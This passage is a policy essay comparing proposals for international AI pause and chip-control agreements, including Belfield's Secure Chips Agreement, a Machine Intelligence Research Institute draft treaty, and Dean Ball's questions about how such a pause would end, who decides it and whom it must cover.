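In the summary, Krueger doesn't explain what would persuade the remaining countries to join. PauseAI wants national leaders to negotiate a global treaty at a summit, because it doesn't expect any country to pause for long while others continue. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a treaty that includes at least the United States and China and restricts development only when AI gets too close to escaping human control. A government could sign that treaty without giving up anything immediately, but the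 members would later have to agree that AI had reached that point, perhaps while one of them was ahead.

### A chip agreement that starts with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would instead begin with the United States and its allies, probably without China. He borrows a rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. Members of his agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

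The agreement needs few active members at first, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield describes four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers document who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
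3. Manufacturers add security features. One would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal, and another would disable the chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run.
4. Members refuse to sell large quantities to any country that stays outside the agency.

Members would lose some sales and have to regulate their own frontier developers. In return, they could keep buying chips and would know that other buyers were following similar rules. An outsider could regain access by complying. Belfield doubts that outsiders could rely on stockpiles, since chips become outdated within a few years. He also expects members to carry out the threat to cut off outsiders, because an unregulated "compute haven" would undercut their own companies. Barrett explained the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions in much the same way.

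The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so it would have little effect on most of the electronics trade. But Belfield thinks hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at export controls and American fear of espionage would probably keep China out of the agency. He argues that his plan is still less antagonistic than the 2024 controls because it gives China a way to get chips again. However, China would have to accept safeguards written by its rivals, and it has less to gain now that the American government considers applications to sell it H200 chips.

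This design seems better suited to getting third countries to follow American safety rules than to stopping the race between the United States and China. It also assumes that frontier developers will keep needing more of the newest chips. Belfield admits that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that need, and a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result is large.

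### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task). Their draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed plan that starts with the United States and China, but they don't think those two countries are enough. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

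The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit others. Each would have a veto. Every member country would accept the same limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of what a large frontier run uses.
- Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
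- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.
- Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Members could keep running existing models and buying chips. The agreement would ban research because the limit on training would not last otherwise. If the computation needed for training keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in about two and a half years.

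#### What happens to countries that stay out

A country that didn't join would lose its supply of AI chips and of the machines for making them. Members would also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. The 28-nanometre process dates from around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, though the drafters suggest that members could withdraw this access too.

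Members would be free to spy on non-members for signs of dangerous work, and the draft encourages them to help one another do so. If they found credible evidence, they would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work.

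Scher and colleagues defend these terms by pointing out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop four countries from getting nuclear weapons. The world survived that, but they believe it would not survive even one superintelligence built too early.

The threats would probably be enough for a small country with no chip industry, but they are much less convincing against a nuclear power. France is the most likely third country to reach the frontier, and neither Washington nor Beijing could bomb a French data centre without risking the kind of catastrophe they were trying to prevent. The legal basis is also doubtful. The drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. France, Britain, Russia and India would therefore have to want to join.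 Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if it serves their interests.

The draft has little power over its two founders, either. A small country that left might hand over its chips, but the United States or China probably wouldn't. The drafters mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or putting key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner quit. If data centres were held this way, involving more countries would make the pact safer.

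Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, followed by yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Other countries could start disclosing voluntarily at that point, using the same forms. Binding limits would come only after the two governments had tested ways to verify compliance. The incident channel and dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in 2026 are early steps in this sequence.

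### Ball's questions

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (March 2026) reprints five questions for supporters of a pause from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025. Ball asks what would have to be true before a pause between the United States and China could end, and who would decide. He also asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres and AI labs elsewhere, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports. Because autocracies commonly use such measures, he asks whether a pause would instead have to be a global agreement, signed at least by every country that could host large data centres.

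The draft by Scher and colleagues came out four months before Ball's questions, but it answers several of them.

They suggest that before the pause could end, researchers would need to show several years of success in solving problems in controlling AI, and there would need to be broad agreement that their methods worked. The council would decide by consensus, so if China thought the conditions had been met and the United States disagreed, the restrictions would stay. That settles who decides, but it gives the country that wants the restrictions lifted a reason to leave. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue proposes that both governments agree beforehand, with advice from scientists, on "red lines" that start a pause and "green lines" that end it. Neither proposal contains a test that both sides could apply and get the same answer.

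#### Money

The draft restricts investment abroad by barring members from funding banned research anywhere, which is much narrower than controlling all capital. The United States already does something similar. Since January 2025 it has prohibited some American investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and required investors to report others. Broader controls would add little while the chip embargo held, because an investor who put a billion dollars into a data centre in a non-member country would still need chips to fill it. The funding ban would matter most for research into training methods that need few chips.

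#### People

Ball's question about researchers is harder to answer. Under the draft, members could monitor where researchers in restricted fields live and work, American and Chinese officials could interview them, and governments would punish those who broke the ban. The draft doesn't take away anyone's passport. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical, so the number of people to watch is manageable. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet weapons scientists after 1994.

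Democracies can restrict their citizens' work abroad without closing their borders. The US chip rules of October 2022 required American citizens to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China, but didn't stop them from travelling there. China has gone further and prevented the founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving the country, as Zvi noted in *AI #161 Part 2* around the time of Ball's questions.

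Even so, a democracy would give up a good deal of freedom if it tracked where its scientists lived and let Chinese officials question them. In a 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think continuing to race would create more. They may be right if the danger from AI is as great as they believe. Someone who thinks it is much smaller has good reason to reject the loss of freedom.

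Revoking passports would not work very well, because many researchers in American labs are citizens of other countries, and the United States can't cancel a French or Indian passport. If such a researcher went home to continue the banned work, only France or India could stop it.

#### Who has to sign

Ball's last question is therefore reasonable, because a lasting halt has to reach every country that could host the work. Pause advocates largely agree. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They disagree with Ball only if he thinks this makes a deal between the United States and China pointless. The two countries could start alone and bring in the others during the year or more those countries would need to catch up.

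The low limit on training means that more countries have to be watched. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, even 1,000 H100s, which dozens of governments could afford, can perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. A higher limit would leave fewer countries to watch but would also permit more capable models.

### Is stopping easier than regulating?

Some advocates think governments could check and enforce a complete halt to AI more easily than they could regulations on it. These advocates set aside the problem of getting governments to agree to a halt.

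If the United States and China allowed their companies to develop AI in approved ways, inspectors would have to find the chips and also work out what each one was doing. The two governments would have to agree on which computations are safe and revise the list as methods change. No existing set of tests can show that a powerful model will never act against its users, and each government would favour tests that its own models pass. A country that decided to cheat would already have the chips and could start within days.

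If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, most of these arguments would disappear. Inspectors would only have to check that no chips or factories remained. A cheater would need to rebuild the chip industry, which Scher and colleagues estimate might take a decade or more, leaving time to respond without a war. Their own draft is a compromise that keeps the chips and bans large training runs. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models aren't doing dangerous work.

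This is a strong argument about compliance between two suspicious rivals, but countries can still find it very hard to accept a rule that is easy to verify. Dismantling the chip industry would take away Taiwan's most important business and deprive everyone of useful AI, including countries that could never have built a dangerous model. It would also give countries more reason to stay out, since the last one with working AI chips would have an enormous advantage.

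The choice of rule also changes which governments need to take part. The strictest kind of halt, in which inspectors dismantle chip factories, would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the other chip producers from the start. A requirement to test frontier models could begin in the United States and China and cover most of the relevant companies, but its inspectors would face all the disputes about safety that a halt avoids.

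#### Pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted Washington to start an effort that other countries would have to join. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that important groups might not engage until the American or Chinese government treated pacing as at least a possibility. It argued that a deal would require shared self-interest but not trust, and wanted the United States to raise the subject at the September talks. Those talks produced no agreement on pace.

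Amodei's November plan consists largely of legislation for frontier companies, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single government could impose these rules on its own companies. With a lead of four to seven months, the United States could impose one such wait and stay ahead, but repeated waits would use up the lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei refers to a "sizable number of actors", which suggests that other countries might also have to slow down.

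Open-weight models complicate any agreement on the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and officials fear that China's open models are putting advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. A joint slowdown would not bring those capabilities back under control.

### Which tasks need which countries

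| Task | Countries that have to take part |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident alerts and notice of large training runs | United States and China |
| Inspecting each other's data centres | United States and China |
| Pausing frontier training for perhaps one to three years | United States and China |
| Testing the strongest models before anyone publishes their weights | Those two and France |
| Tracking all new AI chips or limiting their production | Those two, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
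| Finding chips already in use and checking what they do | Every country with a sizable cluster |
| Keeping banned research from moving abroad | Every country that could employ the researchers |
| Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, or regulating AI in hiring and policing | Nearly all countries |

The United States and China can do the most by themselves on tasks that only require each to control its own companies and monitor the other's. They could begin those tasks without waiting for a wider treaty.

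Tracking chips involves Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would object to a treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan takes part in nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement that includes the United States.

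The help needed from countries with data centres depends on how small a cluster the agreement covers. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on their own, because the buildings are large and use a lot of electricity. It is less clear whether they could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would need the host government's cooperation to find small clusters, because they would rely on sales records, tips from employees and the local police. Two countries could therefore enforce a rule against the largest training runs in much of the world by watching from outside, but they could not enforce the draft's limit of 16 chips that way.

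### Rules written by two powers

Other governments could reasonably ask why the United States and China should decide what everyone may build. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not, and Belfield expects the same objection to his chip agreement. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as chip buyers that could resent losing access.

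The objection applies even more strongly to how Scher and colleagues would run their agreement. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. The two founders could amend the treaty by themselves, while Brazil could only make recommendations. If a member bombed a data centre, the council would judge by consensus whether the attack was justified, so either founder could block a finding against itself. Countries without strong models would also have to stay at their current level, while the owners of the 50 to 100 models already trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025 could keep using them.

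Supporters have a fairly good reply to the objection that the limits themselves are unfair to smaller countries. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, the ban on large training runs would also apply to the United States and China, which have the most to give up. Everyone would share in the protection, and members would have access to chips for permitted uses. The present situation isn't fair to smaller countries either. Belfield points out that American export controls already affect the whole world, and a race between two powers exposes everyone to its risks without their consent.

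None of this explains why only two governments should have a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly. They would let it admit other powerful states and invite all members to a review every three years. Speed is a good reason to let a few governments order an urgent inspection, but a much weaker reason to let them rewrite the treaty or judge their own use of force. Without slowing inspections, the treaty could let ordinary members vote on amendments and have a panel without American or Chinese judges review attacks.

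The founders would have practical reasons to offer this, because they would need other governments' police to find small clusters and their laws to stop researchers from resuming banned work. The non-nuclear countries won a similar concession when they got a renewal date into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
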